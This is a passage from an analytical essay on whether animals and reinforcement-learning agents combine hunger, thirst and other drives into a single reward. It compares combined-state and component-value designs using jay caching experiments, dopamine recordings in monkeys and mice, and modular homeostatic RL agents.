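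We can estimate b from the table if we treat the percentages as utilities. Among people who expected to be full, present hunger raised the rate of unhealthy choices from 26% to 42%, which is 31% of the way to the 78% rate among people who were hungry both times. Among people who expected to be hungry, being full now lowered the rate from 78% to 56%, which is 42% of the way to the 26% rate among people who were full both times. On this rough measure, people are closer to the combined-state agent than to the component-value agent, but they match neither.

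There are two reasons to be cautious about these estimates. First, the researchers varied the time of day and didn't measure hunger, so late-afternoon tiredness might explain part of the effect. Second, the estimates follow Loewenstein and colleagues in treating the choices of people who were in the same condition both times as their true preferences, but those preferences weren't stable. When the researchers let everyone choose again a week later, 62% of the people in the full-both-times group who had picked fruit switched to an unhealthy snack, and the unhealthy share in that group rose from 26% to about 70%.

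Read and van Leeuwen attribute the switch to the extra weight people give to immediate pleasure. Projection bias can't explain it, because these people were no hungrier the second time than the first. So even a person who predicts her hunger perfectly can choose one thing for next week and want another when the time comes.

### Jays that store tomorrow's breakfast

Many researchers doubted that other species take future needs into account at all. The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis holds that only humans can set aside their present motivation to act for a later need. Any foresight in other animals would then come from fixed patterns of behavior or from cues tied to their present needs. In the formula, b would be 1 for every species except ours.

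Western scrub-jays hide food and come back for it later. National Geographic's *Bird-brained jays can plan for the future* reported on experiments with them that Raby and colleagues published in 2007. The jays learned that they would get breakfast if they spent the morning in one compartment but not if they spent it in another. When the researchers later gave them food to hide in the evening, the jays preferred to store it in the compartment where they had learned to expect no breakfast. In a second experiment, each compartment provided a different food at breakfast, and the jays tended to store in each one the food that it would lack.

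These results have simpler explanations. A jay might store food in a place because it associates that place with having been hungry, without any expectation about tomorrow. In the second experiment, it might just prefer to spread each kind of food over several places. Scrub-jays also hide things compulsively, including stones, so only their choice of food and place can be evidence of a plan. Neither experiment set the jays' present need directly against their future need.

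Another experiment with scrub-jays in 2007 did so by using specific satiety, an animal's loss of interest in a food it has just eaten a lot of. The researchers fed the jays one food before letting them hide any, and fed some of them a different food before letting them recover what they had hidden. At recovery, those birds would want the food they had been tired of when hiding. At first they mostly hid the food they currently wanted. After they had recovered their stores and gained experience, they shifted toward hiding the food they would want later.

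The jays could have learned from earlier recoveries which stored food turned out to be rewarding, without imagining a future appetite. This possibility weakens the case that jays plan, but the learned shift is still useful evidence for comparing the two designs. A component-value agent would correctly predict how much of each food it would recover, but it would multiply that amount by its present appetite, so it would keep hiding the wrong food however many trials it had. A combined-state agent could learn to hide the right food by TD learning alone, provided that its learning could bridge the delay between hiding and recovery.

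Cheke and Clayton (2011) extended the work to another species in *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) overcome their current desires*. They report that the jays distinguished between two future desires and provided for each, despite a current motivation that conflicted with their future needs. They argue that this answers the criticisms of the earlier work, but also suggest that associative learning may play a part.

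If we accept Raby and colleagues' interpretation, their result is harder to explain with either design. A model-free agent that has never stored food in the hungry compartment has no learned value for doing so, even if its state includes hunger. A jay that chose correctly at the first opportunity because it expected to be hungry would need a model that predicts both the outcomes of its actions and what it will want when those outcomes occur.

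The pellet example would make a more direct test. An experimenter could train hungry rats on the two paths and vary the size of the first pellet. If the first pellet is tiny, hunger barely changes and both agents should prefer the path with a second, full-sized pellet. If the first pellet is large enough to end the rat's hunger, only the combined-state agent should switch to the path with water.

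## Where in the agent are the drives combined into one number?

An animal at the fork can turn only one way, so its hunger and thirst have to produce a single decision. The combined-state agent combines them in its reward, and the component-value agent combines them when it chooses an action. A modeler could also combine them in the prediction error, or keep them separate and let them compete for control of the animal's movements.

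### One change of need in four designs

Suppose an animal has lived at the fork for a long time with a hunger of 0.8 and a thirst of 0.3. It knows both arms and nearly always turns left. One morning its hunger is 0.1 and its thirst is 0.9, and the experimenter holds both at those levels. Each turn still brings one unit of food or water. To isolate the effect of where the drives combine, we leave hunger and thirst out of the animal's state in all four designs.

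If the drives combine in the reward, the animal has stored values of 0.8 for turning left and 0.3 for turning right, and a change in its body doesn't change them. It turns left, receives a reward of 0.1 instead of 0.8, and with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers its value for left to 0.73. Unless it explores, it makes 12 wrong turns before that value drops below 0.3 and it turns right for the water. A combined-state agent would have separate values for its new condition, so it could turn right at once, but only if it had already learned about the arms in that condition.

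Combining the drives in the prediction error suits an animal that acts from habit. The animal stores how strongly it tends to turn each way, and the error after each turn strengthens or weakens the tendency it just followed. Suppose it predicts food and water separately, multiplies each error by its current need for that resource, and adds the results. Because it nearly always turns left, it expects about one unit of food and no water. On the morning of the change, it turns left and gets what it expected. Both errors are close to zero, so their weighted sum is too, and the habit persists.

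Eventually the animal turns right by chance. It gets one more unit of water than it expected and one less unit of food, for a total error of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8, which strongly reinforces the turn. A day earlier the same turn would have given 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5. The new need changes the sign of the error immediately, but the animal doesn't benefit until it happens to try the other arm.

If the animal combines its drives into one value when it makes a choice, it is the component-value agent. It expects one unit of food on the left and one unit of water on the right, scores the food at 0.1 and the water at 0.9, and turns right on the first trial.

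In the last design, the animal never adds anything up. A hunger system favors the arm with the most food and pushes for it with a strength equal to the animal's hunger. A thirst system does the same for water, and the stronger push wins. This animal also turns right on the first trial.

An experimenter could tell the last two animals apart by adding a middle path that leads to melon, which delivers (0.7, 0.7). Suppose hunger and thirst are both 0.5. An animal that adds up weighted values scores the melon at 0.7 and each arm at 0.5, so it takes the melon. In the competing animal, the hunger system ranks a whole unit of food highest and the thirst system ranks a whole unit of water highest, so the animal never eats the melon. Its two systems share a scale, because the animal compares their strengths, but nothing in the animal represents how good each path is overall.

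### Weighting the reward or weighting the stored value

A robot can have a separate value for each drive and still be slow to respond to a change of need. Konidaris and Barto (2006), in *An Adaptive Robot Motivational System*, represent a robot's possibly conflicting goals as a set of drives, keep the drive levels comparable, and let the priority of each drive change over the robot's lifetime. Millidge and colleagues write the prediction error in this model as

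δᵢ = wᵢ oᵢ(x) + γ Vᵢ(x′) − Vᵢ(x)

The robot then adds the values without weighting them again. The Reward Bases model leaves the weight wᵢ out of the error and applies it to Vᵢ at the moment of choice. If the weights never change, the two models produce the same behavior.

Separate predictions make an agent flexible only if they record amounts and leave need out. On the morning of the change, a robot that learned at the fork by the first rule has a food value of 0.8 on the left and a water value of 0.3 on the right. The animal with a single weighted reward had the same numbers, so the robot makes the same 12 wrong turns.

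van Swieten and Bogacz (2020), in *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, put need in both places. They define the prediction error as the difference between the utility an animal gets and the utility it expected. If m is the drive weight, r the amount of the outcome and V the amount the animal predicts, then

δ = m r − m V

The animal changes V in proportion to m × δ, so it learns at a rate proportional to m². Millidge and colleagues' rule for how need affects learning comes from this.

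They developed it to explain recordings by Cone and colleagues, who trained animals to associate a cue with an infusion of salt. Some animals were short of sodium during training and others had enough. The researchers then tested them in either state and measured the dopamine response to the cue and the salt.

van Swieten and Bogacz simulated 50 training trials with r = 0.5, a weight of 2 for a depleted animal and a weight of 0.2 for one close to balance. With a basic learning rate of 0.1, these settings give the figures below. Each pair shows the response to the cue and then the response to the salt. The last column assumes that a combined-state agent has learned nothing about conditions it has not been in.

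| Trained | Tested | Dopamine response observed | Weight in the reward only | Weight on both r and V | Combined state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depleted | Depleted | Cue | 1.0, 0 | 1.0, 0 | 1.0, 0 |
| Depleted | Balanced | Neither | 1.0, −0.9 | 0.1, 0 | 0, 0.1 |
| Balanced | Depleted | Salt | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0, 1.0 |
| Balanced | Balanced | Neither | 0.1, 0 | 0, 0.1 | 0.1, 0 |

A model that weights only the reward makes the wrong predictions for the second row. It predicts that an animal that learned to value the cue while depleted will still respond strongly to it when balanced, and that the animal's dopamine will then dip when the salt turns out to be worth little. Cone and colleagues saw neither response.

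van Swieten and Bogacz compare their rule with the classical prediction error, which takes no account of need and predicts the same response in all four groups. They are right that the data rule it out. But the combined-state agent fits the data as well as their model does, so the experiment doesn't show that animals keep need out of their stored values.

Longer training could separate the two explanations. In van Swieten and Bogacz's model, an animal with a weight of 0.2 still learns, but a hundred times more slowly than one with a weight of 2. After a thousand trials in balance, it would respond strongly to the cue the first time it was depleted. The combined-state agent would respond only to the salt, however long it had trained in balance.

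### Two reasons for having a single number

In *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*, Byrnes gives two reasons why an agent needs a scalar somewhere. The first is that an agent choosing among several plans has to compare them, and he thinks this requires a single number for each plan.

A commenter on the post replied that the agent only needs an ordering of its options. Strict priority of water over food is one such ordering, and an animal could follow it without assigning numbers to its options. Byrnes answered that he couldn't think of a useful and practical scheme that was fundamentally different from scalars.

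Byrnes is probably right about ordinary trade-offs. An animal that prefers three units of food to one of water, but two units of water to three of food, has to convert between them. It could do this without giving each option its own number, by comparing the food in the two options, then the water, and weighing one difference against the other. This still produces a single number, but the number belongs to the pair of options and exists only during the choice. Byrnes's first reason therefore supports a scalar at the moment of decision but doesn't show that reward is scalar.

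Byrnes's second reason is about learning. An agent can't compare every possible thought and action, so it has to learn which ones to consider. The likelihood that a given thought comes up is a single quantity, and he concludes that the signal that trains it must be a single number too.

Byrnes's second reason, that each tendency needs one adjustment, is less compelling, because different tendencies can receive different adjustments. The error in predicted food could train the tendency to turn left when hungry, while the error in predicted water could train the tendency to turn right when thirsty. Byrnes accepts that an agent could learn a policy in several dimensions, but he expects this to take several times as much computation, whereas he expects extra value predictions to add only a few percent. In a brain, he thinks, a policy in several dimensions would be like building several neocortices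 in parallel, with no obvious way to blend them. His second reason is therefore about efficiency, and it is strongest when the drives share many skills, since a hungry rat and a thirsty rat both need to know how to climb.

Byrnes's proposal has both scalars, a summed value for choosing actions and a summed error for training. Removing one component from the summed value changes the agent's evaluations at once, but not its habits. He imagines a person who suddenly gets no reward from being admired. She would still think of jokes but would no longer want to tell them. A thirsty animal built this way might start toward the food arm of a maze out of habit and then turn back.

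He tentatively links the first kind of scalar to dopamine receptors in the basal ganglia, a group of deep brain structures that includes the striatum, and the second to those in the neocortex. He later wrote that he had come to believe the brain works more or less as he had proposed.

### A common value in dopamine neurons

If the brain combines drives before or during learning, dopamine neurons are a natural place to look for the combined value. In the standard theory, they all signal a single prediction error, so their response to a reward should depend on how much the animal wants it, whatever kind of reward it is.

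There is good evidence that dopamine neurons respond to what a reward is worth to the animal, not just to how much of it there is. Hill, Hickman and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine neurons encode trial-by-trial subjective reward value in an auction-like task*, taught rhesus monkeys to bid for juice under rules that left them worse off if they bid inaccurately. The monkeys' bids for the same amount of juice varied from trial to trial, and the responses of their dopamine neurons varied with the bids. The review *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* argues that this is to be expected because an agent benefits from maximizing subjective value rather than physical amounts.

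An experiment must include both food and drink to show whether they share a scale, and Lak, Stauffer and Schultz ran one in 2014. They first let a monkey choose between pictures that stood for three volumes of juice and two amounts of banana, to estimate how much it valued each. They then showed it one picture at a time, delivered the reward 1.5 seconds later, and recorded from 19 dopamine neurons. They also recorded from 77 neurons while two monkeys worked for different juices with different risks. They concluded that dopamine neurons encode a common subjective value that integrates different kinds of reward.

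On a scale from 0 to 1, the monkey valued the rewards as follows.

| Reward | Subjective value |
|---|---|
| 0.9 ml of juice | 1.00 |
| 1.5 g of banana | 0.70 |
| 0.5 ml of juice | 0.50 |
| 0.2 ml of juice | 0.10 |
| 0.3 g of banana | 0.05 |

A neuron that signaled only a common value would respond more to the large piece of banana than to the middle amount of juice, and less than to the largest amount of juice. One of the 19 neurons that Millidge and colleagues show in detail followed this order. Another responded strongly to differences in the amount of juice but hardly at all to differences in the amount of banana. Its firing fell below its normal rate when the picture signaled 1.5 g of banana, although this was the monkey's second-favorite reward. A third neuron responded to both rewards but was more sensitive to banana.

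### The reanalysis of 19 neurons

Millidge and colleagues' model implies that some dopamine neurons carry more of one component's error than another's, so the team looked for such differences.

The researchers first compared each neuron's response to the largest juice reward with its response to the largest banana reward. If every neuron signaled a common value, neurons that responded strongly to one should also respond strongly to the other. The correlation across neurons was slightly below zero. The researchers then randomly shuffled the juice and banana trials and recalculated the correlation 1,000 times. Every shuffled correlation was higher than the real one.

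Next, they fitted a regression to predict how many times each neuron fired between 150 and 500 milliseconds after the picture appeared. It used the reward's subjective value and an interaction term, which measured whether value affected the neuron more for juice than for banana. Value had a positive effect on all 19 neurons, and the interaction was statistically significant in 7. With a 5% threshold and no correction for multiple tests, we would expect about one significant interaction by chance. When they shuffled the juice and banana labels 1,000 times, they never found as many as 7.

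Millidge and colleagues tested whether the neurons were responding to particular pictures instead of to kinds of reward. They used a model that gave each neuron a separate average response to each of the five pictures, and it fit the data less well for its number of parameters than the model with value and the interaction. They also generated artificial data in which the responses did depend on the pictures, and only 0.8% of those data sets favored the interaction model as strongly as the real data did. The neurons' preferences were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.69 between estimates from the first and second halves of the recording sessions.

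These tests suggest that the differences between the neurons are unlikely to be due to chance, but all the neurons came from one monkey. Millidge and colleagues call their analysis preliminary and say it needs to be confirmed in more animals. They knew of no other published study that recorded single dopamine neurons while an animal saw cues for different types of reward.

Banana and juice differ in taste and texture, so a neuron that seems to track food may instead be responding to those features of banana. Earlier work by Takahashi and colleagues found dopamine neurons that respond to unexpected sensory features of a reward. Lak and colleagues also did not vary the monkey's hunger and thirst, so the recordings don't show whether need changes the weight of each component.

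### Different neurons can still carry one number

Differences in how dopamine neurons respond don't prove that the brain has more than one prediction error. In a model by Lee and colleagues, the neurons respond differently because each receives information about only some features of the situation, but the population as a whole still carries the standard scalar error and trains a single value function.

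The same two neurons can supply one number or two, depending on how they connect to their target neurons. Suppose neuron A signals 0.8 times the juice error plus 0.2 times the banana error, and neuron B signals 0.2 times the juice error plus 0.8 times the banana error. A target that adds A and B receives the sum of the two errors, which is a scalar. A target that computes (4A − B)/3 recovers the juice error alone.

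Millidge and colleagues built a network to test whether such mixtures could train separate values. It had 5 cortical inputs, 50 striatal neurons and 10 dopamine neurons. The connections from the dopamine neurons to the striatum were random and fixed. They trained the network on Lak and colleagues' task while varying the drive weights at random. The connections from the striatum back to the dopamine neurons gradually became similar to the fixed ones, which was enough for learning to work. After training, when only juice had value, the total output of the striatum was close to the subjective value of each juice picture and close to zero for the banana pictures.

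This network combines the drives in the total output of the striatum. The dopamine neurons set how strongly each striatal neuron responds, so they supply the drive weights as well as the errors. Millidge and colleagues suggest that slow background firing could carry the weights while short bursts carry the errors. The simulation shows that this arrangement can work, but it doesn't show whether the striatum uses it.

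The anatomy of the striatum allows its neurons to receive different dopamine signals, as this arrangement requires. Millidge and colleagues cite estimates that dopamine is concentrated enough to act only within about a micrometer of where a neuron releases it, and that the branches of one dopamine neuron reach on average 2.7% of the striatum on its side of the brain. Neuroscientists have often assumed instead that dopamine spreads through the whole striatum, which would give every striatal neuron much the same signal and rule the arrangement out.

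### Food and water in mice and flies

Studies of mice give stronger evidence that food and water affect different dopamine neurons. Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, recorded from individual neurons in the ventral tegmental area. One large group tracked the body's hydration tens of minutes after thirsty mice drank, while different neurons responded to nutrients in the gut. When the researchers infused food and water directly into the stomach, neurons' responses to food were likewise uncorrelated with their responses to water.

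These signals affect learning. When the researchers silenced the dopamine neurons after the mice had drunk, the mice didn't learn to prefer the fluid that rehydrated them better. But the signals are much slower than the bursts that Lak and colleagues recorded. A neuron whose activity tracks rising hydration over half an hour could be supplying a component of reward, a change in the drive weight for water, or both.

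Information about food and water also seems to reach dopamine neurons by different routes. Grove and colleagues traced information about fluid balance through the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that monitors the state of the body. For food, one route runs through the vagus nerve, which connects the gut to the brain. *The gut-brain vagal axis governs mesolimbic dopamine dynamics and reward events* reports that infusing palatable food into the stomachs of mice immediately raised dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum. Dopamine did not rise in mice whose vagal branches to the gut had been cut, even after they had fasted. An equal volume of water had no effect in either group. The water was a test of whether stretching the stomach was enough, so this comparison doesn't show how the same neurons would respond to water in a thirsty mouse.

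Other studies look for neural signals of need itself. *A normative framework dissociates need and motivation in hypothalamic neurons* compares two groups of hypothalamic neurons in mice when the mice could predict that they were about to gain food. A model of need fitted the activity of AgRP neurons best, and a model of motivation fitted neurons with receptors for leptin, a hormone that signals the body's fat reserves. If the distinction holds up, AgRP neurons may carry something like the drive weight for food. *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* concerns the next step, in which hunger changes how dopamine neurons respond to cues. Such gating would place need in the dopamine signal before the animal compares its options, although the weights could act again when it chooses.

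Fruit flies have the clearest separation between drives. Different dopamine neurons respond to sugar, water, courtship and punishment, and each type helps the fly learn about its own kind of outcome. The types connect to output neurons in mostly separate compartments of a brain region called the mushroom body. Millidge and colleagues consider this an almost exact match for the simplest version of their model, in which every dopamine neuron carries one component error. About a hundred dopamine neurons encode at least three kinds of positive outcome. A fly still has to choose between flying toward sugar and flying toward water, so that choice is probably made downstream of these neurons.

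### Mice that are hungry and thirsty at once

The best way to see how drives combine is to study an animal with two strong needs. In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time* (Richman, Ticea and colleagues, 2023), mice that were both hungry and thirsty chose freely between food and water at equal distances. They chose food many times in a row, then switched to water for a while, and the timing of the switch was partly random.

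The simple animal at the fork, by contrast, alternates between food and water once its hunger and thirst are equal. The mice's long runs of the same choice did not save them any walking, because food and water were equally far away.

Richman and colleagues recorded from neurons across the brain and found activity that reflected a lasting goal, which guided the mouse's next choice. In their model, the state of the brain drifts at random over a landscape with valleys for food and water, and the animal's needs change the shape of the landscape. The state tends to stay in one valley until random drift moves it into the other.

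This looks more like competition between drives than a comparison of weighted values on every trial. It also keeps the animal from waiting at the fork forever, because random drift will eventually push it one way or the other. However, the results don't rule out a scalar reward. A single reward would also produce long runs if a modeler added the mouse's current goal to its state and included a penalty for changing goals. The landscape does assign one number, its height, to every state of the brain, but that number governs how the whole system moves and is not the value of food or water.

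### The dispute over a common currency

Neuroscientists who study choices in people and monkeys often look for a scalar in the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. On the common-currency view, neurons there convert different options to one scale so that the brain can compare them. Vamplew and colleagues accept that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of this region, may represent something like a common currency. But they point out that its signals for food are higher when an organism is hungry, and its signals for drink are higher when it is thirsty. They argue that no single objective can explain the system because the "exchange rate" between food and drink changes with need.

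The observation is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a reward whose drive weights depend on internal state already has a changing exchange rate. Vamplew and colleagues have a stronger argument when they say that dopamine's role as an error signal doesn't make it a universal reward signal. An animal that gets exactly the reward it expects releases no extra dopamine, even though the reward is no smaller.

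Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv make a more fundamental objection in *The Case Against Economic Values in the Orbitofrontal Cortex (or Anywhere Else in the Brain)* (2021). They propose that the brain does not normally choose by representing value on a common scale. Animals might instead learn directly which actions to take, or follow simple rules that compare options without valuing them. Many neurons do fire in proportion to subjective value in particular tasks, but Hayden and Niv think this evidence could be explained in other ways.

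Hayden and Niv's objection is strongest against a scalar at the moment of choice. The animal that acted from habit at the fork had no stored value for either arm, only a tendency to turn left or right. But a single weighted error trained those tendencies, so there could still be a scalar in learning even if they are right about choice. Learning would avoid a scalar only if the brain had separate training signals that it never added together, as in the example of one error for turning left when hungry and another for turning right when thirsty.

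### What would count as finding the number

Choices alone can't show whether an animal's brain combines its drives into one number. If the animal's preferences meet the axioms of expected utility, a theorist can always assign numbers to its options that reproduce its choices, whether or not anything in its brain corresponds to them. Neurons whose firing correlates with a scalar fitted to the animal's behavior are better evidence, but testing one kind of reward at one level of need is too narrow. Attention, effort and the size of a reward often vary with its value, so the firing could reflect any of these instead.

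An experimenter could design a stricter test from the preferences of Lak and colleagues' monkey. The monkey valued 1.5 g of banana at 0.7, so if value rises evenly between 0.5 and 0.9 ml of juice, it would have been indifferent between that piece of banana and about 0.66 ml of juice. A signal for common value should be the same for both. The experimenter could then make the monkey thirstier, find the smaller amount of juice that it now values as much as the banana, and check whether the signal is again the same for both. A signal that tracked only juice, or only physical amounts, would fail this test.

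The experimenter would also have to show that the brain uses the signal. Suppose a brief stimulation raises the signal by as much as an extra 0.1 ml of juice does. If the monkey compares its options by this total, the stimulation should make a picture of juice and a picture of banana more attractive by the same amount. It should also have the same effect on the monkey's choices during hunger and thirst, once the experimenter has matched the options again. If stimulation made juice more attractive but left banana unchanged, the experimenter would have found one of the components, not their sum.

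## Does keeping the drives separate make learning faster?

Two agents that would behave identically after unlimited practice can need very different amounts of practice to get there. An animal that learns too slowly will starve, so separate drives could be worth having even if a single reward would eventually produce the same behavior.

At the fork, with a learning rate of 0.1, an estimate that starts at zero gets 90% of the way to the correct value after 22 visits. The component-value agent needs 22 visits to the food arm. The combined-state agent needs 22 visits in each of its 121 combinations of hunger and thirst, or 2,662 in all.

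### Counting states

Suppose an animal lives in a grid of 36 locations and has needs for food, water and salt, each at one of ten levels. The combined-state agent has 36 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 36,000 states, and the component-value agent has 36 × 3 = 108 values.

| Number of needs | Combined states | Component values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360 | 36 |
| 2 | 3,600 | 72 |
| 3 | 36,000 | 108 |
| 4 | 360,000 | 144 |

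Each new need multiplies the combined states by ten but adds only 36 component values. According to *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior*, this exponential growth is one reason standard reinforcement learning is hard to apply to natural behavior. If three needs are measured at twenty levels each instead of ten, the combined states rise to 288,000, while the component values stay at 108.

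The amount of experience the combined-state agent needs is a bigger problem than memory, since any computer can store 36,000 numbers. The agent updates one entry per step, so it needs at least 36,000 steps to update them all. The component-value agent can update everything it stores in 36 steps, because each step through the grid lets it update its predictions of food, water and salt together.

The difference is smaller than these figures suggest for an animal that looks after itself. If it keeps each need within three of the ten levels, it experiences only 27 bodily conditions, which makes 972 states. But most of the states it avoids are emergencies, so it has the least experience in the states where a wrong choice would do the most harm.

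### What the component-value agent knows from the start

Millidge and colleagues object that putting the body's condition into the state increases the number of states, a problem they consider especially serious when needs vary continuously. The animal would then have to learn its values essentially from scratch for every possible setting of its needs.

Their other objection is that the combined-state agent has to learn from experience how need affects value, for example that food is worth more to a hungry animal. The component-value agent multiplies food by hunger from the first trial. *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* describes built-in assumptions like this as "training data in disguise". In that study, an agent without modules needed much longer training than one with them. But the modules separated estimating the situation from valuing it, so the result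 is only indirect evidence about separate drives.

A built-in assumption saves time only if it is close to the truth. Under drive reduction with Euclidean distance, food and water together were worth more than the sum of their separate values. A component-value agent that multiplies and adds will never learn this, but the combined-state agent eventually will. So which agent learns faster can depend on how accurate the values have to be.

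### A room with changing goals

Millidge and colleagues tested their model with changing goals in their 6 × 6 grid, a room with three objects, only one of which was valuable at a time. Each episode started with the agent in a random square and ended when it reached the valuable object, which it had to do as quickly as possible. A different object became valuable after a fixed period, which was 500 steps in the main settings. They ran each agent ten times.

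They compared the component-value agent with an ordinary TD learner, which keeps a single value for each square, and with an agent that uses the successor representation. This agent stores, for every pair of squares, how often it can expect to visit the second after starting from the first, with later visits discounted. Multiplying these expected visits by the reward in each square and summing the results gives the value of the starting square, so the agent can recalculate all its values when the rewards change.

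The component-value agent and the successor agent performed about equally well over a wide range of settings. Both did better than the TD learner, which had to relearn its values after every change of goal. The component-value agent stored 108 numbers, while the successor agent stored 1,296 (36 × 36).

This doesn't show that the component-value agent learns faster than a combined-state agent, because Millidge and colleagues didn't test one. Their TD learner had no information about which object was valuable, like an animal that can't sense its own hunger. A combined-state agent would have had the current goal in its state. With three possible goals, it would have had 36 × 3 = 108 states, as many as the component-value agent had values. Once it had learned each goal, it could have switched between them without relearning. The task shows that an agent does worse when it ignores its needs, but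 it can't show how much including them in the state would slow learning, because needs that are either fully on or fully off produce so few combinations.

The tie with the successor agent also seems to depend on the environment. *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2025) used a grid divided into four rooms, with three goals that took turns being valuable for 1,000 episodes each. When an old goal became valuable again, the successor agent took orders of magnitude more steps to reach it than agents with separate values did. The successor agent's predictions of where it would go reflected its recent behavior, so after 1,000 trips to one goal it predicted that it would go there again.

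Separate values can suffer from the same fault. If each component predicts what the whole agent will do, as in Reward Bases, then an agent that spends a long time pursuing one juice gradually unlearns the value of the other. Mahajan and Seymour's remedy is soft Q-learning, in which each component values the next state by a smoothed maximum over the actions available there:

V(x) = τ log E[ exp( Q(x, a) / τ ) ]

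Here Q(x, a) is the value of taking action a in state x, E is the average over a default way of behaving, and τ sets the amount of smoothing. For two actions worth 1 and 0 that are equally likely under the default, the formula with τ = 0.5 gives 0.72, which is between the average of 0.5 and the maximum of 1. Because the default doesn't change with the agent's current goal, a component's values can stay stable while the agent pursues something else.

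Soft Q-learning earned the most reward in the four rooms. This result comes from a preprint in which the researchers tested their own method, and they didn't include a combined-state agent either. Their strongest guarantee applies to a combined reward that is a smoothed maximum of the separate rewards, not to the need-weighted sum. The result is better evidence about how to train separate values than about whether to separate them.

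### One network or four

*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) makes a more direct comparison. Its simulated animal had four bodily levels to maintain, each supplied by a different resource concentrated in its own part of a grid. The animal could see the resources in the nine squares around it and sense all four levels. Every step lowered each level by 0.004, and standing near a resource raised the matching level. Each level started at 0.5 and had a set point of 5, and the animal had one life of 30,000 steps to learn.

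One version of the animal had a single neural network that learned the value of moving in each direction. It was trained with Keramati and Gutkin's drive-reduction reward for all four needs together. The modular version had four smaller networks, each rewarded only for reducing its own need. The animal added up the four networks' values for each direction and usually moved in the direction with the highest total. Each version had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters in total. The researchers chose the discount factor that worked best for the single network, 0.5, and used it for both versions.

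By the end of training, the single network held its four levels close to their set points, wherever the researchers had placed them. In the direct comparison, it overshot at first and took longer than the modular version to reach stable levels.

The clearest difference was in exploration. The animals began by moving at random and gradually changed to following their learned values, and the researchers varied the length of this transition from 1 to 10,000 steps. The single network did better with more random movement at the start, while the modular version matched or beat the best single networks with almost none. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that pursuing one need also gives the other modules new experience. For example, when the need for food takes the animal to a new corner, the module for water learns about that corner too.

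Halfway through the animal's life, the researchers also fixed one of its levels at 20, far higher than it had ever experienced. The modular version kept regulating the other three levels, but the single network's control of them broke down and did not clearly recover.

In a longer study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), Dulberg, Dubey, Berwian and Cohen reported the same pattern in a variety of environments. The modular agents explored without added randomness, coped with changing environments, and still performed well as the number of needs grew. The researchers attributed the last two advantages to better exploration and more efficient representations inside the networks.

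### Why the modular agent won

Having fewer states to learn can't explain the 2022 result, because every module received all four bodily levels as input, just as the single network did. If their values were stored in a table, four such modules would need four times as many entries as the combined-state agent. Dulberg and colleagues' modular agent therefore differs from the component-value agent, which leaves the body out of its predictions, and the modular agent's success doesn't confirm the argument from counting states.

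The two versions also had different goals. The researchers set the exponents in the drive function to n = 4 and m = 2. For a module with one need, the drive is then the square of the distance from the set point, so the four modules' rewards added up to the fall in the sum of the squares. The single network's reward was the fall in the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of these distances. When the needs are unequal, the second formula gives much more weight to the largest one.

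This matters most in the test with the fixed level, which was 15 units from its set point. Suppose another level is 1 unit short and the animal corrects it. The module for that level gets a reward of 1. By the published formula, the single network gets √(15⁴ + 1) − √(15⁴), or about 0.002. Before the researchers fixed the level, the single network would have received 1 for the same correction if all the other levels were at their set points. So it may have lost control partly because its reward for regulating the other three levels had fallen almost to zero.

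A fairer comparison would be with a single network trained on the sum of the four modules' rewards, which is the reduction to one reward that the construction describes. Dulberg and colleagues didn't include such a network in their 2022 study. The modules' advantage in exploration may well hold against it, because the proposed explanation doesn't depend on the reward formula. It is more doubtful that the result for the fixed level would hold.

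### Learning about many needs from one experience

The count of 36,000 states applies to a learner that treats all bodily conditions as unrelated, which a neural network doesn't do. Suppose the network has learned that turning left is worth 0.8 when hunger is 0.8 and 0.3 when hunger is 0.3. Even a straight line through these two points gives the correct value of 0.5 when hunger is 0.5, a level the animal may never have experienced at the fork.

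Dulberg and colleagues' single network shows that such generalization can work. With ten levels for each of four needs, a table would have to cover 10,000 bodily conditions for every location, and the animal had only 30,000 steps to visit them. The network still learned to reach its set points. Millidge and colleagues' objection about continuous needs is therefore correct for a table but too strong for a learner that generalizes. Such a learner still has to learn how value depends on need, and it can get this wrong in conditions far from those it has met.

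A combined-state agent could also use each trip to update its entries for all 121 conditions, which is called relabelling. Suppose it turns left once, with a hunger of 0.8 and a thirst of 0.3, and gets one unit of food. If it knows how the drive weights work, it can calculate that the same turn would have earned 0.3 at a hunger of 0.3, and so on for the other conditions. Relabelling lets the combined-state agent learn the food arm in 22 visits, the same number as the component-value agent, though with many more calculations per visit.

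On longer paths, the relabelling agent must also know how each outcome would change its needs. For every imagined condition, it must value the next step by what it would do in that condition, not by what it actually did. The method fails if need changes where actions lead, for instance if a starving animal is too weak to reach the end of the arm. When these requirements are met, the relabelling agent can correctly value a second meal that arrives after the first has reduced its hunger, which the component-value agent cannot do.

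But relabelling requires the outcome vector. If the agent received only the number 0.8, it couldn't tell whether it had got one unit of food or 2.67 units of water, since both are currently worth 0.8. If its hunger were 0.3 and its thirst 0.8, the food would be worth 0.3 and the water 2.13. An agent that relabels can still put its needs in the state and maximize a single reward, but it learns from the amount of each outcome. This answers the objection to the combined state, though the separate amounts do carry information that speeds up learning.

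### The cost of separation

Separate predictions can take little extra computation. In *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*, Byrnes estimates that producing twenty value outputs instead of one would add a few percent, assuming the final connections are a very small part of a typical network. He thinks accuracy might also improve, since the separate signals give the network some information about how the reward is made up. Both claims are guesses rather than measured results.

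The size of Dulberg and colleagues' single network supports him on the first point. Its last layer has 4,096 connections, linking 1,024 units to four action values. Separate action values for each of four needs would add 12,288 connections, about 1.1% of the whole network.

Byrnes's much higher figure for separate policies is also an estimate. Separate policies would duplicate all the habits and action sequences the agent has built up. He adds that some learning methods need experience from the policy they are training, and an agent can follow only one policy at a time.

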